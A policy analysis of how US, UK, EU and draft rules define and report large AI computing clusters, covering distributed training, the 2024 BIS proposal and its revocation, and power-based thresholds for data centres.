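Under the executive order, distant sites are always separate clusters, however closely they work together. That made sense when a large training run had to happen in one place. Microsoft has since connected its Fairwater site near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin with a dedicated fibre network. Each site is a single cluster, and the network lets the company allocate work across both. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes them as a network of sites supporting one job.

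Distance alone is a poor reason to count two sites separately, because long-distance links can be far faster than any of the legal thresholds. Epoch AI worked out how to train one model at 23 US sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would process a batch of data in about five seconds, then spend 0.22 seconds combining their updates to the model. This would require 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, 20,000 times the threshold in the 2024 proposal. Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has done this at such a scale, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get enough power. But NVIDIA has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

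The 2024 proposal removed the location test, so it seems to cover such sites. Its introduction refers to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, but the text of the rule refers to "data center networking", as does SB 1047. A company could argue that a cable between two cities is not data center networking. Whether the four sites in the table had to be reported at all would depend on that argument.

The definition would matter less for Fairwater, since each site would exceed the threshold alone. It would affect only whether Microsoft reported one very large cluster or several. Microsoft designed the sites for hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 4-bit training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, so about 10,000 Blackwell chips reach 10²⁰ OP/s.

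MIRI's draft also counts chips together if they "are networked to perform workloads together", regardless of distance or speed. This fits the definition's purpose, but it means that a cluster can be temporary. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes an experiment that trained one small language model on three supercomputers with different hardware and job-scheduling systems. The method worked, but the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Under MIRI's wording, the three supercomputers were one cluster only during the experiment. A register of clusters would need a rule for such cases. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) added a memory limit to the definition to cover dispersed hardware.

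### Shared halls and other uses

Suppose Pell, the property company from the earlier example, rents one hall to the ten tenants in the table. Together they have about 1.2 × 10²⁰ OP/s, but each tenant's network is a separate cluster with a tenth of that. If Pell instead provided one fast network for all ten, their computers would count as a single cluster above the threshold under all three US definitions.

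That would be true even if no tenant could use another's chips, because ownership and control are not part of the definitions. This makes sense for a cloud company like Northgate, which can move chips between customers and could use them all for one job, but not for Pell, which has no access to the chips.

MIRI's draft counts all the tenants' chips together, even if no network connects them. If each of the ten tenants had only two H100s, the hall would contain 20 and exceed the limit. Treating the building as the unit makes inspection simpler, but an inspector would learn little about what any one tenant could do.

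Whether the supercomputer exceeds the US threshold also depends on the number format. Scientific simulations generally use 64-bit numbers for their precision, and 10,000 Rubin chips have a capacity of only 3.3 × 10¹⁷ OP/s in that format. Their 16-bit capacity is 4 × 10¹⁹, still below the threshold, while their 4-bit capacity is 3.5 × 10²⁰, well above it. The scientists may never use 4-bit numbers, but AI companies buy the same chips.

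The operator could also argue that its machine is not for AI. That argument would fail under SB 1047, which covers any cluster that "can be used for training" AI. The executive order's phrase, a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI", is ambiguous. It could describe the kind of arithmetic to count, which would make the supercomputer's actual work irrelevant, or the cluster's purpose, which would exempt a weather centre. The words "theoretical maximum" favour the first reading because they refer to what the machines could do. The 2024 proposal has almost the same phrase and the same ambiguity. MIRI's draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples.

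The inference fleet raises the same question about purpose, but its capacity is above the US threshold even at 16-bit speed. SB 1047 clearly covers it, because the company could switch the chips to training. The executive order and the 2024 proposal cover it too, unless "for training" refers to the operator's actual use. A fleet of chips that could only run models would fall outside SB 1047 but inside MIRI's draft, which counts inference chips as AI chips.

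Reinforcement learning makes a purpose test harder to apply, because running a model is part of training it. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a run in which chips in one data centre adjusted the model while inference chips in another produced its attempts at problems. The inference chips regularly needed the updated parameters, and at first each waited 7.8 seconds for them because all were copying over the slow link between the buildings. With a better system, only two chips waited for that link, for 2.5 seconds, and the others then copied the parameters locally in 0.45 seconds.

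The second data centre's work would ordinarily be called inference, but it was also part of a training run. MIRI's draft would count both groups of chips as one cluster because they worked together, while the executive order would count them separately because they were in different data centres. If asked whether the second group was "for training AI", an operator could reasonably have answered yes or no.

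In the table's last case, an operator has 120,000 H100s in one hall. If they are all on one network, they exceed the US threshold. If the operator puts half of them on a separate network for a large customer, the hall contains two clusters of about 6 × 10¹⁹ OP/s each, and neither reaches the threshold at 16-bit speed. The number of chips and the electricity supply haven't changed. Under MIRI's draft, the hall still counts as one cluster because the chips are in the same place.

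The US texts are less clear about networks that only software divides. Operators often separate customers through the settings of shared switches, while cables still connect every machine in the hall. The hall remains one cluster if "connected" refers to the cables, but if it refers to the settings, whether the hall counts as one cluster could change several times a day. The cable reading fits better with a "theoretical maximum", since the operator could recombine the chips without installing anything. It would also mean that a regulator didn't have to track every change of settings.

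## The United States reporting rule for cluster owners, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (available on GovInfo) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a)(ii) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The report had to disclose the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster. The order's definition of a cluster determined who would have to report.

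Another clause covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Their developers had to report much more than cluster owners, including their training plans, the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft.

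The cluster duty required less information but applied to more people. It covered individuals and organizations of every kind, whether or not they planned to train a model.

The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from cluster owners, but did not itself bind the owners. Commerce also had to set the technical thresholds, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and update them regularly. Until it set them, the interim threshold was 10²⁰ OP/s.

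### The January 2024 survey

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by issuing a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. BIS is best known for export controls, but it also surveys industries that matter to national defence. According to its later Federal Register notice, it surveyed companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

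The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore chose the recipients by their models, although the order's cluster duty did not depend on models. A laboratory that trained on its own chips would have been an obvious recipient, but a supercomputing centre or cloud company with 150,000 chips and no models of its own might never have received the questionnaire. The BIS press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a pilot.

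### Notices, questions and deadlines

BIS released its proposal for a permanent system on 9 September 2024 and published it in the Federal Register two days later, with public comments due by 11 October. The press release described a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers, and Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a law firm's summary, used similar terms. The proposed text was broader, covering US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and every organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches. It also treated universities and research centres as companies.

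The rule would have required notice of two "applicable activities": conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the threshold. Anyone who did either, or planned to within six months, would have had to email BIS by the next quarterly date. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

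Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025 and Northgate, the cloud company from the earlier example, planned to buy 110,000 H100s and connect them on 1 November. At 16-bit precision, the chips would together have a capacity of about 1.09 × 10²⁰ OP/s, just above the threshold.

| Date | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Notices cover plans up to 15 October, so Northgate has nothing to report |
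| 15 July 2025 | Notices cover plans up to 15 January, so Northgate reports the planned cluster |
| 1 August 2025 | BIS sends its questions (the date is invented, because the proposal gave BIS no deadline) |
| 31 August 2025 | Northgate's answers are due |
| 15 October 2025 | Northgate reports the plan again |
| 15 January 2026 | Northgate reports that it now has the cluster |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Northgate sends seven quarterly statements that it has no new activities |
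| After 15 October 2027 | Northgate sends nothing more unless it has a new activity |

If BIS told Northgate that its answers were incomplete, Northgate would have 14 days to resubmit them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification, though it could ask for more time.

Companies would have reported every three months on their plans for the next six, so the government would have learned of a well-planned cluster three to six months before it existed. It might have learned of a sudden purchase only after the deal closed. If Northgate had decided on 16 April to buy a finished cluster from a competitor and closed the deal in May, BIS would first have heard of it on 15 July.

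In its comment on the proposal, MIRI asked BIS to require prompt notice of any large change of plan, for example within one business week. It warned that a laboratory might otherwise have an incentive to start a risky training run just after sending a report. A delay in reporting matters less for clusters than for training runs, because a hall for 100,000 chips takes much longer than a week to build. But a company can quickly buy or lease an existing cluster, and an operator with two networks in one hall can join them without buying more chips.

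### Acquiring a cluster and keeping one

The order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The proposed regulation replaced possession with "coming into possession", which is an event on a particular day rather than a continuing state.

Read literally, the regulation would not have covered clusters that already existed. A company that had connected its chips in 2023 would have had nothing to report when the rule took effect, because it was not acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster. The government's information would also have gone out of date. Northgate, for example, would have stopped writing to BIS after October 2027, even if it kept the cluster running.

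BIS evidently wanted more than that. It wrote in the proposal's introduction that companies which "have developed" large clusters would have to report, and would continue to report for as long as they met the requirements. By that description, the seven statements were for companies that no longer met the requirements. But the text of the regulation applied the seven statements to any company without a new activity. An official could have tried to interpret the text using the introduction, but a company's lawyer would have had the stronger argument, because only the text would have become law.

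Selling a cluster was not an applicable activity either. If Northgate had sold its cluster to another US company, the buyer would have had to report it. If Northgate had shipped the chips to a foreign buyer abroad, nobody would have had to notify BIS under this rule (though export controls might have applied), and the government's list would still have shown the cluster as Northgate's. MIRI asked BIS to collect details of all sales and disposals of hardware in the previous six months, including who received it.

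The rule also had a gap for foreign companies. It defined covered organizations by the law they were formed under, not by where their chips were. The definition included a US company with a data centre in Norway, but it seems to have left out a foreign company that ran a cluster in Texas without a US subsidiary.

### Four topics about models

Once a company had sent its notice, BIS had to ask it about at least four topics:

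1. its work on training dual-use foundation models, and the security of that work;
2. who owns and holds the weights of such models, and how they protect them;
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things;
4. other information about the safety and reliability of such models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

None of the questions is about clusters. If Northgate trained no models, it could have truthfully answered "none" to the first three. BIS would then have learned only one of the three facts the order required about each cluster, that it existed. The regulation did not require the notice to give the other two, location and capacity, so BIS would have had to ask for them.

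BIS could have done so, because the list was a minimum and the closing words of the fourth topic are broad enough to include a large cluster controlled by unknown parties. BIS could also have put the questions in the instructions it planned to send after each notice. But owners could not have known in advance what they would have to disclose, and a later administration could have dropped the questions without changing the rule.

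MIRI proposed a fifth topic, covering the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters. Under it, BIS would collect the number and type of chips, the speed of the links between them, expansion plans, electricity use and long-term power contracts. The chip and link data would have let officials calculate a cluster's capacity themselves, in any number format, and check where the owner had drawn the cluster's boundary. Electricity use would have given them a rough independent check on the number of chips.

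MIRI also wanted to know how an operator would shut a cluster down in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the power took three hours because the building had no universal switch. MIRI wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous AI development, which goes well beyond surveying an industry.

In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked for a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware. A registry would avoid several of the problems above, because an entry would follow the hardware when an owner sold it, would not lapse after seven quarters with nothing to report, and would depend less on the owner's view of where one cluster ends. It would also require much more administrative work, since officials would have to record sales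 of hardware by people who owned far less than 10²⁰ OP/s. Chaudhry also recommended a confidential channel for workers at the covered companies to pass on information, which would give BIS another way to find out about a missing or false report.

Both organizations wanted the rule to require more reporting, but a cloud company might have disliked some of their requests. MIRI wanted operators to report the identities of customers who bought significant amounts of computing time, including customers below the reporting threshold, because a customer might make several small purchases to avoid it. MIRI also wanted operators to report the split between training and inference, and acknowledged that they would need to know what their customers were doing. Many customers rent computing time on the understanding that the operator will not look at how they use it.

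Another objection is security, because a single government file with the location, defences and customers of every large US cluster would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. MIRI suggested three levels of secrecy, with the strictest for information such as unpublished training methods and the location of model weights, and warned that a leak could be a serious liability for data centres. MIRI did not accept that sensitivity was a reason to collect less. The law would have kept the reports from the public unless the President found that withholding them was contrary to the national defence.

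### Fifteen companies at most

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It gave no separate figure for clusters. The lower end is plausible for that date because reaching 10²⁰ OP/s required about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. However, the true count may have depended on the number format used to measure OP/s, which BIS had not specified.

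The estimated total reporting burden was 5,000 hours a year. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. The cost per company would be higher if fewer companies had to report, but still tiny compared with the price of 100,000 AI chips.

Reporting under the AI rule would have taken each covered company around 30 times as long as BIS's ordinary surveys do. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Business Surveys for National Security Checks* (2025), a summary of a government notice, puts those surveys at about 11 hours for each of some 28,000 businesses, or roughly 308,000 hours in total. But the rule would have added less than 2 per cent to that total, and BIS concluded that it did not need to revise its overall estimate.

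The estimate was also based on a fairly modest set of questions. If BIS had adopted MIRI's list, which includes customer data and a breakdown of each cluster's work, a large cloud company would probably have needed more than 83 hours a quarter.

### The Defense Production Act

The reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs. Section 705 allows the President to require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to Commerce, which had passed it to BIS.

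BIS had to connect commercial AI with defence. It argued that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products, and other countries were working to adopt them, so BIS said American defence manufacturers needed access to good ones. The government therefore had to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to develop them or had the hardware to do so. If it found too few, it could act to stimulate development.

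The rest of BIS's case was about safety. The armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can sabotage, and they must prepare for adversaries who use AI models to develop weapons. BIS therefore wanted test results and cybersecurity details.

This second part is harder to fit to the Act. Congress defined "national defense" as programmes in fields such as military and energy production, homeland security and space, together with directly related activity. Most people who use large AI models are not doing this kind of work. If use by defence manufacturers were enough to bring a technology under the Act, the government could demand quarterly reports from almost any large industry, since nearly all of them sell something to the military. BIS strengthened this objection when its press release called the information vital to ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards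 for safety and reliability". Section 705 authorises the government to collect information, and the proposed rule contained no such standards.

BIS also had good arguments. The Act gives the President wide discretion over what information is necessary, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security. The Act also refers to "reports" without limiting how often the government may ask for them, which helps answer the complaint that a standing quarterly duty is different from a single industry study.

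The cluster duty had a firmer legal basis than the model duty. BIS's industrial surveys usually cover production, investment, supply chains and research. The number and location of the machines that produce AI models are similar subjects, as the number and location of shipyards would be. The results of a test for biological-weapons knowledge are further from what the surveys normally cover. A court could have upheld the cluster duty while rejecting some of the questions about models, but BIS never issued a final rule for a court to consider.

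BIS's proposed rule relied on companies to identify themselves by email and answer questions truthfully. It included no programme of inspections, although section 705 of the Act refers to inspecting premises and property.

### Which order revoked it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the text of Executive Order 14148 and Trump's letter of 17 March telling the Speaker of the House that it had revoked the AI order.

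Executive Order 14110 had already been revoked when Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Some accounts mistakenly credit the later order with the revocation, which is understandable because its opening section says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies". The later order told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

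The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect reports on clusters but left the proposed rule and the Defense Production Act in place. BIS had cited the order as authority for the rule, along with the Act and an older order that delegated the President's powers, and those two remained in force. In principle, Commerce could still have issued a final rule, but it would have had to rewrite much of the justification, which relied heavily on the revoked order's requirements.

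The proposal remained pending for at least several months. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025) describes the agenda as a twice-yearly list of rules that agencies are working on or have withdrawn. The second Trump administration released its first edition on 4 September 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the BIS entries, which list the cluster rule at the "Final Rule Stage".

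The final-stage label is poor evidence that anyone was still working on the cluster rule, let alone that it was about to take effect. The same list gave that label to a rule on ending certain tariff investigations and another on re-exports. Commerce later withdrew both, according to *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later agenda by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The summary doesn't list the cluster rule as either pending or withdrawn, but it covers only rules that affect international trade and may have left out a domestic reporting rule for that reason alone.

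### Federal law in late 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no general federal duty to report a computing cluster. The order that called for one is no longer in force, and Commerce does not seem to have finalized the rule. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up voluntary testing of AI models. Some federal export rules do require reports about advanced chips. One set, which BIS introduced in January 2025, concerns certain higher-risk customers of the chip industry, so it does not provide a list of the clusters that Americans already hold.

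As long as the Act's survey powers remain in force, BIS could still send cluster owners a mandatory questionnaire without a new rule, as it did with model developers in January 2024. BIS had intended to collect the AI reports through its existing programme of industrial surveys, and in August 2025 Commerce sought approval to continue what appears to be the same programme. However, a survey goes only to companies that officials have already identified, so it would not reach the owners of unknown clusters, whom the proposed rule would have required to come forward.

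## Thresholds set in megawatts

A mandatory survey could reach more cluster owners if officials had a list of sites that use enough electricity to run a large cluster. The European Union has collected reports from data centres above a certain power capacity since 2024. In 2026 the UK Parliament and the US Congress were considering bills that would also identify large data centres by their power in megawatts (MW). The British government wants data centres to withstand cyber attacks and breakdowns, while the EU reporting requirement and the American bills mostly concern energy, water and pollution. These aims have little to do with the dangers of powerful AI models.

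### The UK bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would extend Britain's cyber-security rules for essential services, such as drinking water and transport, to data centres. *Data centres*, a government factsheet last updated in March 2026, illustrates the risk with the July 2022 heatwave, when two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed and most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down.

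The rules would apply to a data centre with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW. Rated IT load is the power that the installed computing equipment receives in normal operation, excluding cooling. The threshold is 10 MW for an "enterprise" data centre, which serves only the organization that owns it.

The bill's impact assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), explains the difference by noting that a shared data centre serves many organizations, while an enterprise centre meets the internal needs of one, which often has strong controls of its own. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that problems at a small enterprise site are less likely to interrupt services that many people rely on.

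That reasoning works for outages but less well for AI. The bill would place a duty on a landlord who rented a 9 MW hall to nine small businesses, but not on Tern, the laboratory from the earlier example, if Tern owned the same hall and trained its models there.

The department estimated that the 1 MW threshold would cover 182 of 224 known sites, or 81 per cent. It also considered thresholds of 0.5 and 5 MW, which would have covered about 91 per cent, roughly 22 more sites, but rejected them because they might cover office server rooms and would burden small businesses. But the 224 sites may not be the whole sector. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from Parliament's science office, estimates that the UK has around 450 large data centres.

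In February 2026, MPs debated using capacity as a trigger. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026), one member objected that capacity is measurable but "not the same as criticality". A large site that serves as a backup may matter less than a small one that many services depend on. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that capacity was a proxy, and that the bill's rules on "critical suppliers" would cover some smaller sites. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed a more direct remedy in the House of Lords. Her amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would cover a data centre of any size if Ofcom, the communications regulator, thought an incident there was likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

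Ofcom would run the scheme. An operator would have three months from its designation to send Ofcom its name, address, contact details and nominated representatives. The factsheet's list does not include the rated IT load, which triggers the duty, or the number and type of chips. The address is the operator's, which may differ from the site's. Ministers could add items later through secondary legislation.

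The operator's other duties would be heavier. It would have to manage the risks to its systems, alert Ofcom within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident or near miss, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff and enter premises. Sites run by the intelligence agencies or handling secret government data would be exempt.

The bill is not yet law. It completed its Commons stages on 16 June 2026 and entered committee in the Lords on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that it then reached the Lords' report stage, and ITPro's *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* still called it a bill in November. *Expert commentary what the cyber security resilience bill means for organisations today*,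 by the cyber-security company NCC Group, expects Royal Assent in early 2027. Even after Royal Assent, the data-centre duties would start only once ministers had made further regulations.

Singapore's parliament went further in October 2026 by passing a Digital Infrastructure Bill that introduces licensing (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, and the regulator can fine companies up to $1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore.

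### The EU's energy reports

The EU's threshold is half the UK's lower one. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, the owner or operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report on its energy performance every year. A 2024 Commission regulation lists the figures they must report, including floor area, installed IT power, electricity and water use, and waste heat reused. The EU has no higher threshold for enterprise sites, so Tern would have to report on its 9 MW hall if the hall were in France. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

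The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each year by 15 May. The reports go into a European database, but the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. The Commission and national governments must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The directive also required the Commission to review the data in 2025 and consider proposing minimum performance standards.

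### Two American bills

Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would cover every facility with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whatever it is used for. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, operators of new facilities would have to send estimates to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 180 days before opening. Operators of existing facilities would have to make a first disclosure within 180 days of the law's enactment, then report every year.

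The reports would cover water, emissions, backup generators, the electricity the site contracts for or consumes, and whether it generates its own. Both agencies would publish the annual reports on their websites. The bill would also override confidentiality agreements that restrict the required disclosures, which could affect landlords and power companies as well as operators.

An operator that negligently failed to report could owe up to $50,000 a day. One that sent a materially misleading report or knowingly failed to report could owe up to $100,000 a day. A 30-day delay could therefore cost up to $1.5 million if it was negligent, or $3 million if it was knowing. States could choose to enforce the law, but the draft doesn't name a federal agency to enforce it in states that don't.

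The bill's disclosure duties don't depend on whether a facility is used for AI, but its tax provisions would deny an accelerated tax deduction to an "AI data center" unless it met a green-building standard. To count as one, a facility would need at least one graphics processing unit, and at least 20 per cent of the facility would have to be for developing or running AI. King & Spalding point out that the bill gives no method for calculating the 20 per cent. An operator could get a different figure depending on whether it measured floor space, electricity, chips or hours of use.

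Warner also introduced S. 5061, which would require developers to register frontier AI models and give the National Security Agency access to them before release. The bill defines those models by what they can do, so neither of Warner's bills relies on training compute.

H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, has a higher threshold and applies only to AI. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced it in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill covers a facility or connected group of facilities that houses equipment for training or running AI and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. The operator would report the facility's or group's environmental effects to the EPA each year, and the agency would publish everything except confidential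 commercial information.

Enforcement would be more lenient than under S. 5054. The EPA would first ask for corrective action and could impose a penalty only if the report was more than six months late. The bill sets no amount, but the penalty would depend on the size of the facility and the length of the delay. A 2024 Senate bill on the same subject proposed voluntary reports and set no power threshold.

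Neither S. 5054 nor H.R. 9183 appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. H.R. 9183 went to two House committees, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version, S. 4727, with four co-sponsors. King & Spalding wrote in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House, which should improve H.R. 9183's prospects there.

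A third bill, H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, got further. It passed the House 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it. The bill would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need. It would not require any reporting, but Broadband Breakfast suggests that its 100 MW threshold could replace the 50 MW one in a future reporting bill.

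### Converting megawatts into capacity

As a round figure, each H100 needs 1 kilowatt. The chip itself draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling uses the rest. At that rate, 1 MW supports about 1,000 H100s, with a combined capacity of about 10¹⁸ OP/s.

NVIDIA's example site for its newer Rubin chip has 40,000 chips on 100 MW, or 2.5 kW per chip. A megawatt therefore supports only 400 Rubin chips, but each is much faster. The table assumes that all the power goes to AI chips and their supporting equipment, and it uses speeds without sparsity.

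| Threshold | H100s | H100 capacity, 16-bit (OP/s) | Rubin chips | Rubin capacity, 16-bit (OP/s) | Rubin capacity, 4-bit (OP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW (EU) | 500 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 200 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 MW (UK, shared) | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 400 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 MW (UK, enterprise) | 10,000 | 10¹⁹ | 4,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 25 MW (S. 5054) | 25,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
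| 50 MW (H.R. 9183) | 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 20,000 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 MW (H.R. 9340) | 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The H100 figures assume 1 kilowatt per chip and are probably a little high. In Epoch AI's database of AI sites, cooling and other overheads add about 30 per cent to the computing equipment's power use. If the chip alone takes 700 watts, a total of 1 kilowatt leaves very little for the rest of the server. At a more cautious 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the H100 figures would fall by nearly 30 per cent.

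A cluster of H100s needs about 100 MW to reach the 10²⁰ OP/s threshold in the 2023 executive order. A cluster of Rubin chips needs about 63 MW at 16-bit precision, 14 MW at 8-bit and 7 MW at 4-bit. If 4-bit operations count, a British laboratory could have such a cluster in its own data hall and stay below the UK's 10 MW threshold for enterprise sites.

Whether the American bills would help to locate a training run depends partly on the chips it uses. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s, which draw about 32 MW. A site of that size would have to report under S. 5054 but not under H.R. 9183. The same run on Rubin chips at 16-bit speed would need about 8,000 chips and 20 MW, which is below both thresholds.

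### How good a unit is power?

Power has several practical advantages over OP/s. The electricity company meters it and has commercial reasons to measure it accurately, so a regulator can check an operator's figure against an outside record. The industry already uses the unit. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), notes that people usually express a data centre's capacity as the maximum power it can draw. A megawatt is also the same whether the chips use 16-bit or 4-bit numbers, so a power threshold avoids the dispute over number formats that the American cluster definitions left open.

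A site's maximum power also tends to change slowly. In Britain it can take years to get permission to connect to the grid. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), Microsoft recently pulled out of a deal for a £2 billion AI data centre at Loughton in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. A data centre operator can split one cluster into two in an afternoon by rearranging its networks, but it can't double its grid connection that quickly. On-site generators are a partial exception, and the British government plans to let some data centres use them while they wait for a grid connection.

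However, a company's computing capacity can grow without any change in its power supply. Suppose Northgate, the cloud company from the earlier example, replaced its 8,000 H100s with Rubin chips and kept the same 8 MW supply. It could power 3,200 of them, and its 8-bit capacity would rise from 1.6 × 10¹⁹ to 5.6 × 10¹⁹ OP/s, but its entry in a power register would stay the same.

Lawmakers also have to specify what power a threshold counts. The UK bill counts only the power for computing equipment, while H.R. 9183 uses the facility's peak load or rated capacity. If overheads add 30 per cent to the computing load, a facility that draws 50 MW in total has about 38 MW for its computers. The American thresholds would therefore be somewhat lower if they were measured as in the UK bill.

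Rules that use power thresholds must also define which buildings count as one facility. Three neighbouring 20 MW buildings with separate meters would each fall below both American thresholds if counted separately. The term "connected group" in H.R. 9183 may have been meant to cover such cases, but "connected" could mean linked by a cable, a shared power supply or a common owner.

For an AI regulator, the largest drawback of a power threshold is that it doesn't distinguish AI computing from other uses. Banks, hospitals and video services need megawatts too. Clark and colleagues put the UK's total data-centre capacity at about 2 gigawatts, and Legal 500 reports that most of it was not built for AI. Many of the 182 sites the UK bill would cover are therefore likely to hold few AI chips. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, expected its AI reporting rule to cover 15 companies at most. Raising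 the power threshold would exclude many ordinary sites, but also the smaller clusters that newer chips make more capable.

H.R. 9183 deals with this by adding AI equipment to the test. That would make the list more relevant, but the test would be less simple than one based on power alone, because the EPA would need to know what equipment a facility contained and could no longer tell from an electricity bill whether it had to report.

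### What an AI regulator could learn from these registers

The published reports under S. 5054 would be the most useful of the three, even though the bill does not address AI. They would identify large sites and show how much electricity each contracts for or consumes. The agencies would receive estimates for new sites at least 180 days before opening, about as early as the longest notice under the proposed US cluster rule. An AI regulator could use the electricity figures to calculate an upper limit on each site's computing capacity.

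A site's reported power supply would put only a very loose ceiling on its computing capacity. A site with a 60 MW supply could hold 60,000 H100s, with a 16-bit capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ OP/s, or 24,000 Rubin chips, with a 4-bit capacity of 8.4 × 10²⁰ OP/s. It could also hold ordinary servers and no AI chips. Annual consumption would narrow the range a little. If the site used 300 gigawatt-hours in a year, its average draw was 34 MW, so it was either partly empty or often idle. But the regulator still could not tell whether the site was training a model, running one or streaming films.

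The EU reports contain similar energy data from much smaller sites, but individual entries are confidential. Officials entitled to see them could look for unusually large or fast-growing sites, while a researcher with only the national totals could not identify individual clusters.

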